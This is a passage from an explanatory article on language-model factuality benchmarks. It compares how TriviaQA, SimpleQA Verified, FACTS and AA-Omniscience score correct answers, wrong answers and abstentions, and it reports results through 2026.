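### Short answers and long ones

A TriviaQA answer contains one fact, but people often ask models for explanations that contain dozens, and small error rates add up in long answers. If each statement has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with 20 statements is entirely true only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). In practice, the content of an answer also varies, because a model may omit facts in which it has low confidence or add details that nobody asked for.

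The FACTS suite, by Cheng and colleagues, gives some evidence on whether models that rank well on short answers also rank well on long ones. In its Parametric test, models give short facts from memory, and in its Grounding test, they write long answers based on a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Across the 15 models in the December 2025 results, the rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order. Grok 4, for example, ranked third on Parametric and tenth on Grounding.

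These tests differ both in answer length and in whether they supply the text, so comparing them doesn't show how well accuracy on short answers predicts accuracy on long answers written from memory. A short test is still somewhat useful here, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't reliably include it in a longer answer, and checking one fact is much easier than checking dozens.

### Tests built to replace TriviaQA

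Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, consider TriviaQA saturated and say that it no longer distinguishes well between leading models. Their benchmark and the other recent ones use harder questions, but they treat abstention differently:

| Test | Questions | Main score | When guessing raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11,313 in the usual development set | Share correct | Always |
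| SimpleQA | 4,326 | F1 of two accuracy rates | Above half the model's current F1 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | F1 of two accuracy rates | Above half the model's current F1 |
| FACTS Parametric | 2,104 | Share correct | Always |
| AA-Omniscience, 2025 version | 6,000 | Share correct minus share wrong | Above a 50% chance of being right |

**SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified.** OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 with questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The F1 score here has nothing to do with shared words. It combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over only those the model tried to answer, which simplifies to:

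F1 = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

Each additional attempt adds one to the denominator, so a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 55.6, so a 28% chance was enough. The score therefore discourages only guesses that are fairly unlikely to be right.

Haas and colleagues found many flaws in the original SimpleQA. For instance, it had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of its answers were dates. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, corrected answers and allowed a margin of error for many numerical answers. They then made the benchmark harder by removing questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could all answer.

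This selection may have affected the ranking. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about four points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher. Selecting questions that a model gets wrong lowers its score, and possibly the scores of related models.

The ranking also depends on which of the accuracy rates we use:

| Model | Attempted | Correct, of all | Correct, of those attempted | F1 |
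|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 34.4% | 35.5% | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 28.3 |

Claude Opus 4 ranks last of these four models on F1 and second on accuracy on the questions it attempts. Its accuracy score probably overstates its factuality, because it may have skipped the hardest questions.

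For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues collected questions that reflect what users ask about and kept those with answers in Wikipedia. They discarded every question that any of five open-weight models answered correctly, and three people checked each remaining question and answer. Half of the questions are private, and the data science platform Kaggle runs the tests.

The main score is accuracy over all questions, which favors guessing, but the leaderboard also reports how often models decline to answer. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-5 on accuracy, 57.0% to 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for o3, and was more accurate on attempted questions, 64.3% to 58.2%.

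Filtering the questions with five open-weight models puts those models, and probably their relatives, at a disadvantage. If one of them was an earlier DeepSeek model, part of V4-Pro's large lead over V3.2 on this test comes from the filtering. Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced the first set of reference answers and grades the responses. Cheng and colleagues found that a panel with judges from three companies gave the same ranking, which makes bias in the grading less likely but doesn't rule out an effect on which questions they kept.

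The overall FACTS score is the average of four tests, which are Parametric, Grounding, a test with web search and a test with images. This makes it broader than TriviaQA, but the average can hide large differences between a model's results on the individual tests. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, ranked first overall but fourth on Grounding.

**AA-Omniscience.** An automated agent wrote this test's questions from authoritative sources in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident. The score runs from −100 to 100:

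score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The ranking under this rule differs sharply from the ranking by accuracy. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy in the 2025 paper, at 39%. But when GPT-5 didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time. That is about 49% of all questions, so its score was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the top score, 4.8, although it answered only 36% of the questions correctly.

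Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring has an odd result, since a model that refused every question would score 0 and rank fourth out of 36. The penalty of 1 for a false answer is also a choice. In medicine, a false answer may do far more harm than "I don't know", while a person looking for ideas may not mind a few false answers.

### Results from 2026

Scores on the newer tests have risen fast. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led FACTS Parametric with 78.93%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

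The top score on AA-Omniscience rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 with GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models scored lower on the new version, but Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new version, 68%, but its overall score was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Together with its score of 54, this implies that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Gemini ranks higher if a wrong answer loses a full point, and Claude ranks higher if it loses less than about half a point.

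A low rate of false answers doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly, either. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It must have declined to answer nearly every question it couldn't get right.

Epoch AI, by contrast, tries to stop models from abstaining. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch has told models in its prompt since August 27, 2026, that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. The new prompt cut the average rate of declining across the retested models from 15% to under 1%. Epoch's ranking is now a cleaner measure of what models know, but it no longer shows which models decline to answer when they don't know. A "SimpleQA Verified score" may therefore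 come from a test that discourages abstaining or from one that doesn't.

### What TriviaQA is still good for

TriviaQA remains useful for models that still get many of its questions wrong. The six small models in *Beyond Math and Code* scored between 52% and 75% on it, but none reached 6% on SimpleQA. Scores that low make SimpleQA a poor measure of improvement in these models, just as TriviaQA is a poor measure for models that answer nearly all of its questions correctly.

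Developers can use TriviaQA to compare small base models, or successive versions of a model during training. Base models rarely decline to answer, so it matters less that TriviaQA gives no credit for abstaining. The benchmark has many questions, and scoring answers by string matching takes almost no compute.

Researchers also use the dataset to check whether a change to a model has damaged or improved its recall. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) uses it because many of the questions have one well-defined short answer. Since the model answers the same questions before and after the change, some of the dataset's flaws affect both scores about equally.

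Such comparisons need enough questions to keep the margin of error small. In *System X*, the modified model scored 14.3% and the original 12.0%, a difference of only seven correct answers out of 300 questions. With the 500 questions in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, a single score still has a margin of error of up to 4.4 points. The full development set would cut this to less than one point.

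A model's score can rise without the model learning more facts. *Beyond Math and Code* trained six models, including OLMo, with rewards based on a text corpus, and OLMo's TriviaQA score rose from 68.6% to 81.3% after only 100 training steps. The training probably made OLMo better at producing answers it had already stored, since the model seems unlikely to have learned thousands of trivia answers in so few steps.
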